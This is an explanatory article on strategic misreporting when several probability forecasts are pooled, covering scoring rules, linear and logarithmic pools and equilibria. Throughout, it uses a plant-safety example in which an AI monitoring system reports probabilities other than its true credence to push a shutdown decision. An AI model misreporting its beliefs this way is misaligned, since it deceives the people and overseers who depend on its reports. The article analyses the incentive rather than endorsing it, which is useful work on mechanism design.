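# Strategic misreporting by sources who know how their probabilities will be pooled

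## Pooled probabilities, scoring rules and how the truth-telling guarantee is lost

Opinion pooling means combining several probabilities for the same event into one. It is common when someone has to decide under uncertainty and has more than one adviser. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, mention meteorology, national security, climate science, epidemiology and economic policy as examples. Strategic misreporting happens when an adviser who knows the combining rule reports a probability other than the one they believe in order to change the result.

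A *source* is anyone or anything that reports a probability, such as an AI system, a plant operator or an outside expert. Its *credence* is the probability it actually assigns to the event, and its *report* is the probability it states. The *pooler* is the person, institution or program that sets the combining rule in advance and acts on the *pooled probability*, the single number the rule produces.

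Statisticians have studied which combining rule gives the best single probability, and have mostly taken honest reports for granted. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, notes that each of the standard pooling rules has sound axioms behind it, on the assumption that the sources cooperate and report their true beliefs. A separate literature worked out how to pay a forecaster so that honesty is the best policy, but it mostly considered one forecaster at a time, without regard to how the forecast would be used. Neither literature covers a source who contributes to a pool and has something to gain from the result.

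A chemical plant has a valve that may fail in the coming week. An AI monitoring system puts the chance at 0.40, and the human operator puts it at 0.10. The plant's management, the pooler, gives the two reports equal weight and shuts the plant down if the pooled probability reaches 0.30. Both sources know the weights and the threshold.

### Three ways to turn several reports into one

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the reported probabilities. If source $i$ reports $r_i$ and has weight $w_i$, with weights that add up to 1, the pooled probability is

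$$P = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n.$$

The *logarithmic pool* averages log odds instead. The odds of an event with probability $r$ are $r/(1-r)$, so a probability of 0.40 has odds of two to three, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The pooler averages the log odds and turns the answer back into a probability:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = w_1 \ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} + \dots + w_n \ln\frac{r_n}{1-r_n}.$$

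The *median* is the middle report when the pooler sorts them by size. With an even number of reports, the usual convention is the midpoint of the middle two.

Neyman and Roughgarden imagine a meteorologist who must give a governor one number for the chance that a hurricane hits Miami. The meteorologist has three equally trusted weather models, which put the chance at 10%, 25% and 70%. The table shows this case next to the valve case.

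| Rule (equal weights) | Hurricane: 0.10, 0.25, 0.70 | Valve: 0.40, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.25 (midpoint) |

With honest reports, none of the three rules shuts the plant down.

The linear and logarithmic pools can give very different results when one report is close to 0 or 1. If a well-informed model gives 0.1% and a poorly informed one gives 20%, the linear pool gives about 10% and the logarithmic pool about 1.6%. Neyman and Roughgarden see this as an advantage of the logarithmic pool for extreme weather, since a calibrated model that gives a very low probability must have good evidence for it. They also note that the linear pool is used far more often, despite empirical evidence that the logarithmic pool often does better.

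Pooling by the median instead of the mean sacrifices little accuracy. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, ran their AI forecasting system ten times on each of 498 questions and compared ways of combining the runs. They used the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. The mean of the ten runs scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138, against 0.1182 for a single run. In a survey of the general public on the same questions, the median did clearly better than the mean (0.145 against 0.159). These sources had no reason to misreport, so the comparison doesn't show how either rule performs when sources have one.

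Alur and colleagues pooled the same system's forecasts with human judgement, in the form of prices from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. On 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology, the best-fitting linear pool gave the AI a weight of 0.33 and the market 0.67. It scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the market alone and 0.126 for the AI alone (lower is better). This gain is modest, and pooling does not always help. On an easier set of questions, the blend did slightly worse than the AI alone. When *ForecastGym* (2026) mixed the average of four models' forecasts with a market price, even the blend that gave the market a weight of 0.8 did slightly worse than the market alone (0.179 against 0.176). Human and AI judgements can also be combined inside the market, as in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*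 (2026), where people trade alongside trained algorithmic agents on whether scientific findings will replicate.

AI reports also carry more weight with decision-makers than they used to. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic as saying that customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions, and adds that the company has worked for the British government. Neither article suggests that any of these systems shades its forecasts. But if a pooler gives an AI a fixed, known weight of one third, everyone involved can work out that a shift of 0.30 in the AI's report moves the pool by 0.10.

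### Why a lone forecaster does best by telling the truth

Suppose for the moment that only the AI reports. The pooler cannot see a credence, but it can wait to find out whether the valve fails and then pay according to how close the report came. Let $x$ be 1 if the valve fails and 0 if it does not. The *quadratic score* pays

$$s\,\bigl(1-(r-x)^2\bigr),$$

where $s$ is the most the AI can earn. A report of 0.40 earns $0.64s$ if the valve fails and $0.84s$ if it holds. The idea comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950, according to the short history in *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026), was looking for a way to check weather forecasters and probably had no theory of subjective probability in mind.

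Now let the AI's credence be $q$. By its own lights the valve fails with probability $q$, so its expected score is

$$s\,\bigl[1 - q(1-r)^2 - (1-q)r^2\bigr] = s\,\bigl[1 - q(1-q) - (r-q)^2\bigr].$$

The report $r$ appears only in the last term, which subtracts a square, so the expected score is highest when that square is zero, at $r = q$. With a credence of 0.40, the AI expects $0.76s$ if it reports 0.40, $0.75s$ if it reports 0.50 and $0.72s$ if it reports 0.60. A lie of size $d$ in either direction lowers the expected score by $sd^2$.

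A payment with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) defines a rule as proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The quadratic score is strictly proper, and so is the *logarithmic score*, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Multiplying a proper score by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves it proper. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) analyses a football contest that adjusted the quadratic score in this way, awarding $100 - 400p^2$ points, where $p$ was the probability an entrant had given to the losing team. An entrant who gave a team a 99% chance gained 99.96 points if it won and lost 292.04 if it didn't, while a 51% pick gained 3.96 or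 lost 4.04.

The proof needs three conditions that are easy to overlook because they never show up in the algebra:

- The source cares about its score and nothing else, and cares about it in proportion, so that twice the score is worth twice as much.
- The pooler scores the source on its own report.
- The report changes neither whether the valve fails nor whether anyone finds out.

The conditions for the truth-telling guarantee fail fairly often in practice. The football contest gave prizes to the entrants with the highest totals, so an entrant who was far behind late in the season had a reason to make bolder picks than it believed in, even if the scoring rule was proper. Carvalho and Larson also report an observation from Daniel Friedman's 1983 work on scoring rules that experts with a reputation to protect tend to stay near the likely consensus, while experts with a reputation to build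 overstate whatever they expect the consensus to understate.

Sometimes the scoring rule itself rewards misreporting. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives an example using a version of the Brier score that weights forecasts by participation, in which a forecaster who believes 60% improves their score by 12% by reporting 75%. The company Good Judgment had already raised the problem with IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, during a forecasting tournament the agency ran, but other participants voted to keep the rule.

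An improper scoring rule can be fixed by replacing it with a proper one. The valve case is harder to fix because its scoring rule is already proper, yet there is still an incentive to misreport.

### A gain from every point of pooled probability

A source's *stake* is anything it gains or loses from the pooled probability or the decision, apart from its score. Most models of forecasting assume that experts have no stake, which Boutilier calls "patently false" for many real uses. His examples are a company division that misstates demand for certain products to get more of the research budget, and a hiring committee member who misstates the odds that a candidate will accept a job elsewhere, to influence the order of offers in favour of a preferred candidate.

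For the AI at the plant, a stake need not involve anything like a motive. It is enough that whatever its developers trained it to maximise goes up when the pooled probability does. Perhaps they reward it for every accident avoided and charge it nothing for lost production, and the maintenance budget for the valve rises in step with the pooled probability. Say the AI gains $v$ for each unit by which the pooled probability rises, that is, for a move all the way from 0 to 1. Under the linear pool with weight $w$, raising its report by $d$ raises the pool by $wd$ and brings in $vwd$. The lie costs $sd^2$ in expected score. So the AI does best with the $d$ that makes

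$$vwd - sd^2$$

as large as possible. The slope of this expression is $vw - 2sd$, which is zero at $d = vw/(2s)$, and the best report is

$$r = q + \frac{vw}{2s}.$$

A report must lie between 0 and 1, so a very large stake moves it only as far as one of those limits. An operator who loses when the probability rises has a negative $v$ and shades the report downward by the same formula.

With equal weights and $v = 0.4s$, the AI reports 0.50 instead of 0.40 and the pool comes out at exactly 0.30. A stake a tenth as large, $v = 0.04s$, still moves the report to 0.41. Any stake, however small, has an effect, because the gain from a lie is proportional to its size and the penalty is proportional to its square, so the gain exceeds the penalty when the lie is small enough. At $v = 0.04s$, a lie of 0.01 brings a gain of $0.0002s$ and a penalty of $0.0001s$, while for a lie of 0.02 both are $0.0004s$.

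This is not a quirk of the quadratic score. Neyman and Roughgarden set out a result of Leonard Savage's, that every proper score corresponds to a convex function $G$, the expected score of an honest source, and that a source with credence $q$ who reports $r$ expects the height at $q$ of the tangent to $G$ at $r$:

$$G(r) + G'(r)(q-r).$$

If $G$ is smooth, the slope of the expected score in $r$ is $G''(r)(q-r)$, which is zero at the honest report $r=q$. A stake that adds a constant incentive to report higher or lower therefore moves the best report away from $q$, to the point where $G''(r)(r-q) = vw$. The quadratic score has $G'' = 2s$ everywhere, which gives the formula above.

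The stake and the score affect the lie only through their ratio, so a pooler who doubles $s$ halves the lie but never removes it. The lie grows in proportion to the source's weight, and the pool moves by $vw^2/(2s)$, so a source with twice the weight shifts the pooled number four times as far. This is a problem for a pooler who gives the most weight to the best-informed source. The operator's report does not appear in the formula, so the AI can work out its own best report from its weight, its stake and its credence, without knowing what anyone else thinks.

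The AI here uses *exaggeration*, reporting a probability further from the other reports than its credence is, in order to move the pool. The operator can do the same in the opposite direction. When both exaggerate, they settle on an equilibrium in which neither gains by changing its report alone, and the resulting reports may be far from both credences.

### A gain from the decision

A pooled probability often matters only because someone uses it to make a yes-or-no decision. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least half. A forecast of 0.4 where 0.2 would be right does this person no harm, since both are below the threshold and lead them to leave the umbrella at home. This partly helps a pooler. If the AI reports 0.45 instead of its true 0.40, the pool rises from 0.25 to 0.275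 and the plant still keeps running.

A source with a stake in the decision can also misreport by just enough to change it. In Boutilier's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is below some threshold and rent a banquet hall if it is above. The town's weather forecaster is related to the owner of the hall. When the forecaster's credence is just under the threshold, a tiny overstatement moves the ceremony indoors and barely lowers the forecaster's expected score under a proper scoring rule.

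Suppose the AI at the plant gains a fixed amount $B$ from a shutdown, whatever then turns out about the valve. With the operator at 0.10, the AI needs a report $r$ for which $(r + 0.10)/2 = 0.30$, so it must report 0.50. This is 0.10 above its true probability and costs it $0.01s$ in expected score, so misreporting is worthwhile if $B$ is more than one hundredth of the maximum score. If a perfect forecast would earn the AI a thousand dollars, a gain of slightly more than ten dollars from a shutdown is enough. Pay for a single forecast is usually small compared with what a plant loses or saves by closing for a week, so this threshold does little to prevent misreporting.

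The price depends heavily on how close the honest pool already is.

| AI's credence | Pool if both are honest | Report needed for shutdown | Cost in expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.50 | $0.0004s$ |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | $0.01s$ |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | $0.04s$ |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | $0.16s$ |

Proper scoring does give some protection. An AI that agreed with the operator would need a stake of $0.16s$ before lying became worthwhile. The protection is weakest in close cases, where the pooler most needs honest reports. It also depends on the AI's weight. If the weight is cut from 0.5 to 0.4, the AI has to report 0.60 to trigger a shutdown, which lowers its expected score by $0.04s$. If the weight is below about 0.22, even a report of 1 will not trigger a shutdown.

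Unlike the calculation for a smooth stake, this one assumes that the AI knows the operator's report. If it does, it tells the truth when $B$ is below $0.01s$ and reports 0.50 when $B$ is above that. If it knows only that the operator's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.20, each 0.01 it adds to its own report, from 0.40 up to 0.60, adds five percentage points to the chance of a shutdown, and the stake in the decision behaves like a smooth stake again. The AI's best report is then $0.40 + 2.5B/s$, so with $B = 0.04s$ it reports 0.50 and gets its shutdown half the time. Hiding the other reports therefore makes a large lie less attractive at moderate stakes, but makes some lie worthwhile at every stake, however small.

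To raise the logarithmic pool to 0.30 against an operator at 0.10, the AI has to report about 0.62, which costs it about $0.05s$ under the quadratic score, five times as much as under the linear pool. But lowering the logarithmic pool is easier. If the operator drops its report from 0.10 to 0.001, it gives up about $0.01s$ and pulls the logarithmic pool from 0.21 to under 0.03, whereas the linear pool would fall only from 0.25 to 0.20. This happens because the difference between 0.10 and 0.001 has a large effect on the logarithmic pool but little effect on the quadratic score. Neyman and Roughgarden show that each proper score has a matching pool, which is the linear pool for the quadratic score and the logarithmic pool for the logarithmic score. If the operator is paid by the logarithmic score, on a comparable scale, the same lie costs it about $0.13s$. A pooler who picks the pool for its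 accuracy and the score for its familiarity can therefore let a source move the pool a long way at little cost.

### Pay for the accuracy of the pooled number

Giving all the sources the same goal is the obvious repair, but it does not stop them from misreporting. Suppose the pooler, who wants the pooled probability to be accurate, pays each source by the quadratic score of that probability, and no source has a stake in the decision. The sources still misreport, even though each of them gains only from making the pool accurate.

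If the score goes to the pooled probability $P$, the proof of honesty shows that a source with credence $q$ expects to lose $s(P-q)^2$, so it does best when the *pool* equals its credence. Carvalho and Larson prove more generally that, under the quadratic score, a source expects a higher payment from an opinion the closer that opinion is to its own. They use this result to justify a pooling method in which experts give more weight to opinions near theirs. Here the same property gives the source a reason to misreport. The AI believes 0.40, sees that honest reports would produce 0.25, and expects to lose $0.0225s$ from the difference. A report of 0.70 moves the pool to 0.40 and recovers the whole loss. Under the logarithmic pool, the report that does this is 0.80. Either way, the plant shuts down, and the AI has misreported in an attempt to help.

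In general, if the other reports average $m$, a source of weight $w$ that wants the linear pool at $q$ has to overshoot by

$$r - q = \frac{1-w}{w}\,(q - m).$$

A source paid for the pool's accuracy exaggerates more when it has less weight, because it has to cancel more of what it sees as other people's error. A source that gains from a high pooled probability does the opposite, exaggerating more when it has more weight because its report moves the pool further. With a weight of a quarter, the AI would need to report 1.3, but it can report at most 1. Paying partly for the pool's accuracy and partly for the accuracy of the source's own report doesn't help much. With equal payments for each, the AI reports 0.46 and the pooled probability is 0.28.

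The AI's incentive to misreport depends on its continuing to disagree with the operator. Suppose it regarded the operator's 0.10 as good evidence and revised its own probability to 0.25. It would then want the pool at 0.25, and could get that by reporting 0.40, the figure it held before it heard from the operator. Sources paid for the pool's accuracy report their separate judgements only when they accept that the rule, with its weights, combines those judgements correctly. An AI that thinks the operator is careless, or that both of them are relying on the same faulty gauge, will adjust its own report to correct for that. The correction may be justified, but the pooler can't tell from the number alone.

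Robin Hanson's market scoring rule rewards forecasters for the accuracy of a collective probability and preserves the incentive to report honestly, but it gives up averaging. As *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes it, the mechanism keeps one current probability, which each forecaster in turn may replace. The forecaster's payment is the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. Because the new probability replaces the old one instead of being averaged with it, a forecaster does best by reporting its own credence, at least if it moves once and has no outside stake. The forecasters therefore do the combining themselves, each deciding how much weight to give the current probability.

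A pooler can also keep its weights fixed and pay each source on that source's own report. Neyman and Roughgarden consider an agent who earns a proper score on the pooled number and hires several experts, paying each one the same score on that expert's own report, scaled by the expert's weight. If the agent combines the reports with the pool that matches the score, it makes the same profit whatever the outcome. At the plant, with honest reports, that profit is $0.0225s$ whether or not the valve fails. The pooler can therefore afford to score each source on its own report, and if the sources have no outside stakes, the honesty proof again holds for each of them.

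However, scaling the pay by weight leads to larger lies when the source has a stake in the decision. A lie now costs $wsd^2$, so the weight cancels out of the earlier formula and the best report becomes $q + v/(2s)$. For the AI with $v = 0.4s$, the best report rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and the cost of forcing the shutdown halves to $0.005s$.

### When the decision touches the outcome

The figures for the shutdown all assume that somebody can settle afterwards whether the valve would have failed, say by testing it on a bench. Often nobody can, because the valve never comes under load if the plant closes. An AI whose report causes the closure therefore prevents the event its score depends on. Wang and Pfeiffer report that when a decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule can be relied on to keep the forecasts honest, because only the chosen action reveals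 its result. A report can also change the outcome, for instance when a high number prompts the operator to tighten the valve. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) finds that strictly proper scores stop rewarding the truth in two classes of models where the forecast shifts the real probability, and that the false report that scores best varies widely with the scoring rule and the model. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) looks for scores that still reward the truth in such cases, with some success under restrictive conditions. These problems don't depend on the choice of pool, and they would affect even a source that cared only about its own score.

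## What happens when an AI and its operator both know the averaging rule

If each source wants the pooled probability to equal its own credence and nobody scores the individual reports, that is enough to push reports to 0 or 1 under a linear pool. A source paid for the accuracy of the pooled number has this motive, and so does an operator with no financial interest who trusts their own figure and thinks the plant should act on the right one.

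### The best reply to a known report

Let a source have credence $q$ and weight $w$, and let $h$ be the other source's report (with several others, $h$ is their weighted average). The pool is $wr + (1-w)h$. Setting this equal to $q$ and solving for $r$ gives the best report:

$$r = \frac{q-(1-w)h}{w}.$$

If the calculated report is above 1, the source reports 1, and if it is below 0, the source reports 0, which brings the pool as close to $q$ as possible. The overshoot is the same one worked out earlier for a source rewarded for the pool's accuracy. At equal weights, the AI again answers the operator's honest 0.10 with 0.70, which puts the pool at 0.40 and shuts the plant down.

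The operator can use the same formula against an honest AI. It gives −0.20, so the operator reports 0 and the pool falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The AI can move the pool by 0.15 and the operator by only 0.05, because the operator's credence of 0.10 leaves less room to exaggerate downward than the AI's 0.40 leaves to exaggerate upward. If they swapped credences, the operator would have the advantage, so the difference doesn't come from one of them being a machine.

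### When the operator answers

An operator who sees the AI's 0.70 has a reason to respond, and the AI then has a reason to respond to that.

| Step | AI's report | Operator's report | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| AI replies | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Operator replies | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 |
| AI replies | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |

These reports are an equilibrium because the pool is exactly where the AI wants it, and the operator, who would like a lower pool, can't report less than 0. If each source is paid by the quadratic score of the pool, the AI now expects to lose nothing and the operator $0.09s$, compared with a pool equal to their own probability. Honest reports would have cost each of them $0.0225s$.

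One of the two has to end up at a limit. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* that when all the credences differ, at most one source reports a number strictly between the limits. A source that can still move in both directions must already have the pool at its own credence, or it would move, and this can't be true of two sources with different credences. If there is such a source, it gets exactly the pool it wants, and all the others report 0 or 1.

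They also show why the replies settle down instead of going round in circles. Define

$$\phi = P^2 - 2\,(w_1q_1r_1 + \dots + w_nq_nr_n).$$

When source $i$ changes its report, $\phi$ changes by exactly as much as that source's squared error $(P-q_i)^2$. Any change that reduces a source's error therefore also lowers $\phi$, and the equilibria are the points where $\phi$ is smallest. *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules* (Yamamura and Kawasaki, 2013) shows that, for a wider family of averaging rules, best replies converge to an equilibrium from any starting point.

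A pooler who understands these incentives still can't fully undo the misreporting. If the AI reports 0.80 and the operator reports 0, the pooler can work out that the AI believes 0.40. But the operator would have reported 0 whether they believed 0.01, 0.10 or 0.39, so the pooler can't recover the operator's actual credence.

### The median inside the average

Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, give the equilibrium for any number of sources. In their model a group invests shared wealth according to the pooled probability, and everyone has logarithmic utility, so a source with credence $q$ expects

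$$q\ln P + (1-q)\ln(1-P).$$

This is the logarithmic score of the pooled number. With two possible outcomes and $n$ equally weighted sources, the equilibrium pool is

$$P = \text{median}\left(q_1,\dots,q_n,\tfrac1n,\tfrac2n,\dots,\tfrac{n-1}{n}\right).$$

The extra values are phantom reports, although no pooler added them here. They arise because the sources report 0 or 1, and the average of $n$ such reports is always a multiple of $1/n$. With two sources, the only phantom value is one half. In the valve case, the pool is the median of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, which is 0.40.

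When both credences lie on the same side of 0.50, the pool equals the less extreme one. Suppose the AI's credence is 0.40 and the operator's is lower. The operator's strongest move is to report 0, but the AI can still put the pool anywhere from 0 to 0.50, including at 0.40. Similarly, with credences of 0.70 and 0.90, the equilibrium reports are 0.40 and 1, and the pool is 0.70. When the credences lie on opposite sides of 0.50, such as 0.40 and 0.70, one source reports 0 and the other reports 1, so the pool is 0.50 whatever the exact credences.

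Adding sources doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the plant also consults an outside expert who puts the chance of failure at 0.20. Honest reports would average 0.23, and the plant would keep running. In equilibrium the AI reports 1 and the other two report 0, so the average is one third and the plant shuts down, even though two of the three sources think the chance is well below the threshold.

Of the theorem's three assumptions, logarithmic utility matters least when there are two outcomes. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) derives the same kind of median while assuming only that each participant has one preferred value and likes the result less the further it is from that value. The quadratic score would therefore work just as well.

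The assumption of fixed disagreement matters much more. Chambers and colleagues call the sources' disagreement "stubborn", meaning that neither treats the other's credence as evidence. If the AI and the operator talked it over and both came to believe 0.25, any pair of reports averaging 0.25 would be an equilibrium, including honest ones. Stubbornness is plausible when the two trust different models of how valves wear out, but less so when one has seen an inspection report that the other hasn't.

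The third assumption is that the sources know one another's credences and the pooler doesn't. This is a little hard to reconcile with the second, because the AI has to know that the operator sincerely believes 0.10 and still learn nothing from it. If the sources don't know one another's credences, the equilibrium can be very different, as the uniform example below shows.

With two outcomes, the equilibrium pool at least stays between the lowest and highest credence, so no change can improve it for one source without making it worse for another. That guarantee fails with three outcomes. Chambers and colleagues give an example that fits the valve. Suppose the AI thinks the valve is equally likely to stick open or work normally, and the operator thinks it is equally likely to work normally or stick shut. Honest reports would average to a quarter for stuck open, a half for working normally and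 a quarter for stuck shut. In equilibrium, each source overstates the failure that the other rules out, and the pool gives each outcome one third. Both sources would have preferred the honest average, since each expects a logarithmic score of about −1.10 from the equilibrium pool and −1.04 from the honest one.

### Unequal weights

A pooler who trusts the operator more might give the AI a weight of only 0.2. Against an honest operator, the AI would then need to report 1.6 to bring the pool to its own probability. It can report at most 1, which makes the pool 0.28. If the operator then reports 0, the pool falls to 0.20. Neither source can now move the pool closer to its own probability, so it stays at 0.20, which equals the AI's weight and is not what either source believes.

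Renault and Trannoy show that, in general, the equilibrium pool is the median of the sources' credences and the running totals of their weights. The totals run from the source with the highest credence to the one with the lowest and leave out the final total of 1. With two sources, the only running total is the weight of the source with the higher credence, so in the valve case the pool is the median of 0.40, 0.10 and the AI's weight.

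| AI's weight | Pool if both are honest | AI's equilibrium report | Operator's equilibrium report | Equilibrium pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.115 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 | 0.205 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |

When the AI's weight is between 0.10 and 0.40, the pooled probability equals that weight, so the pooler in effect chooses the probability by choosing the weights. Above 0.40, the pooled probability stays the same and the AI just has to exaggerate less. In equilibrium, an AI weight of 0.30 is enough to shut down the plant, whereas with honest reports it would have to be at least two thirds.

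Misreporting can move the pool only so far. In a later paper on large groups, Renault and Trannoy find that if the average preferred value is one half, the equilibrium result lies within roughly 0.2 of it. For any number of sources, the equilibrium pool is at most the square root of the honest average. If the equilibrium pool is $P$, every source with a credence below $P$ reports 0, so the sources with credences of at least $P$ must hold a combined weight of at least $P$. The honest average is therefore at least $P \times P$. If the honest average is 0.50, the pool can be at most 0.71.

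Even within this bound, the pool can be wrong by a large factor when the event is rare. Suppose ten equally weighted sources estimate the probability of a serious accident, and nine put it at essentially 0 while one puts it at 0.10. If they all report honestly, the average is 0.01. If the worried source reports 1 instead, the average is 0.10, ten times as high.

### Why the logarithmic pool gives small weights no protection

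Under the linear pool, a source with a weight of 0.2 can add at most 0.2 to the result. The logarithmic pool sets no such limit, because it averages log odds, which can be arbitrarily large. To put the pool at $q$, the source needs

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{1}{w}\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-(1-w)\ln\frac{h}{1-h}\right].$$

If the operator reports honestly, cutting the AI's weight makes the AI report a more extreme number without changing the pooled probability. The AI reports 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) at equal weights and about 0.999 (864 to 1) at a weight of 0.2, and the pool is 0.40 in both cases.

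When the operator responds, the exchange has no natural stopping point, because each source can always report a number closer to 0 or 1. With equal weights, the operator answers the AI's report of 0.80 with about 0.003. The AI then goes to 0.993, the operator to 0.00009, and the AI to 0.9998. Each full round multiplies the AI's odds by 36. A report of exactly 0 forces the pool to 0 unless the other source reports exactly 1, in which case the formula is undefined.

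Capping the reports makes the weights matter again. Suppose the pooler accepts nothing below 0.01 or above 0.99. With a weight of 0.2 and an honest operator, the AI can still raise the pool to 0.30, which is just enough for a shutdown. If the operator also exaggerates, the AI reports 0.99, the operator reports 0.02, and the pool is 0.10, the operator's own credence. With equal weights, the same caps leave the pool at the AI's credence of 0.40. With caps of 0.05 and 0.95, an AI with a weight of 0.2 could raise the pool only to 0.24, even if the operator were honest.

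A cap makes the pool less accurate when sources are honest, because the logarithmic pool makes good use of very low reports from well-informed sources, and the cap discards them.

### Exaggeration, counter-exaggeration and the need for limits

The escalation doesn't depend on the sources disagreeing about the facts. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, study sources that each observe a different aspect of a problem and report it to someone who averages the reports. They all agree that the right answer is the average of what they have seen, but each also has a known bias $k$ and would like the decision to be that much higher or lower. A source that could report any number at all would add to its true observation

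$$\lambda = nk + (\text{the total amount by which it expects the others to understate}).$$

The first term is exaggeration. It is multiplied by $n$ because the source's report makes up only $1/n$ of the average. The second is *counter-exaggeration*, the extra distortion a source adds to cancel the distortion it expects from the others.

With two sources and opposite biases, these terms can't be reconciled. Suppose the AI has a bias of 0.05 and the operator has a bias of −0.05. The AI's distortion would have to be 0.10 minus the operator's, so the two would have to add up to 0.10. The operator's would have to be −0.10 minus the AI's, so they would also have to add up to −0.10. They can't do both, so each side keeps adding to its distortion. Rausser and colleagues prove that without limits on reports there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, that is, no equilibrium in which each source settles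 on a definite report for each thing it might observe. With limits there is exactly one, in which all but at most one source hits a limit with positive probability.

The linear pool has an equilibrium because probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1, whereas the uncapped logarithmic pool has none. Rausser and colleagues find that tighter limits, although they rule out the most extreme reports, do not help groups whose biases are balanced, with as much pull upwards as downwards. If the limits are narrower than the range of things the sources might observe, widening them makes everyone better off. Once they cover that range, widening them further makes sources exaggerate more but changes no one's expected payoff, because the others allow for the exaggeration. Narrow limits do harm because a source at a limit sends the same report for many different observations.

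That result depends heavily on the biases being balanced. If one side has more room to exaggerate, a cap can change which side wins. Renault and Trannoy show that a cap on high reports multiplies each running total of weights by the cap. In the valve case with equal weights, a cap of 0.50 gives a pool of 0.25, which happens to be the honest average. But the same cap would prevent either source from reporting that the valve will probably fail. A pooler who sets a one-sided cap needs to know in advance which side will exaggerate too much, and by how much.

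### What each source knows, and who reports last

So far, each source has known the other's report or been able to work it out. A source that can do neither, and wants to minimise the expected squared gap between the pool and its credence, can replace $h$ in the best-report formula with the other's *expected* report. Whether the AI overstates or understates its credence then depends on what it expects the operator to report.

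Li and colleagues work out a case where each source knows only that the other's credence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With equal weights, a source with a credence of 0.25 or less reports 0, one with 0.75 or more reports 1, and one in between reports $2q - 0.5$. The AI, with a credence of 0.40, understates the risk by reporting 0.30, because it expects the operator to report 0.50 on average and wants the pool to be lower than that. The operator reports 0, so the pool is 0.15, lower than the 0.25 that honest reports would give. With an AI weight of 0.2, both sources report 0 and the pool is 0, below both credences.

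The even spread of credences is a poor assumption for valve failures, which are usually unlikely. If the AI expected the operator to report 0.05, it would report 0.75. Still, the example shows that an AI that is wrong about the operator can push the pooled probability in a direction the AI itself would consider wrong.

Whether it helps to report last also depends on whether the credences are known. If they are, the order makes no difference with two sources and a linear pool. If the operator goes first and reports anything up to 0.80, the AI can still bring the pool to 0.40. If the AI goes first, it reports 0.80, and the operator's best reply of 0 leaves the pool at 0.40. The same reasoning works for any two credences and any weights.

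If the credences are unknown, reporting last can be a large advantage. Under the even spread of credences and with equal weights, a source that reports first and knows the other will reply does best by reporting 0 or 1. If its credence is below one half, it reports 0, which keeps the pool from going above 0.50. The last source then knows the first report and can use the formula exactly.

| Order | AI's report | Operator's report | Pool |
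|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Operator first, AI last | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| AI first, operator last | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In both sequential cases, the pool ends up at the last reporter's credence. Operators commonly review the AI's estimate before adding their own, which lets them determine the pooled probability and gives them a chance to catch errors. If the AI instead saw the operator's entry before reporting, the AI would determine the pooled probability.

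Collecting the reports at the same moment removes this advantage, but it doesn't make either source honest, as the first row shows. It also protects the pool only if each source reports once. If the plant asks for hourly updates and shows everyone the latest figures, each source can adjust its report in response to the other's. Li and colleagues point out that the sources need to see only each other's reports to do this, not the credences behind them. The AI and the operator would reach reports of 0.80 and 0 by the steps in the earlier table.

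### Why the operator has the same incentive

These calculations are the same whichever source is the AI. The best report depends on the source's credence, its weight and the other source's report, and an operator can work it out on paper. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) likewise treats combining the inputs of an expert panel and those of a set of AI agents as instances of one general problem. In the valve case, the operator misreports too, giving 0 instead of an honest 0.10, and a pooler who audits only the AI would miss this.

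The differences are mainly in what each side can find out. An operator who can run the same AI system on the same sensor data may see its number before reporting. An AI with access to the plant's records may have years of the operator's past estimates, from which it can predict the next one fairly well. Either kind of access brings the game closer to one in which the credences are known.

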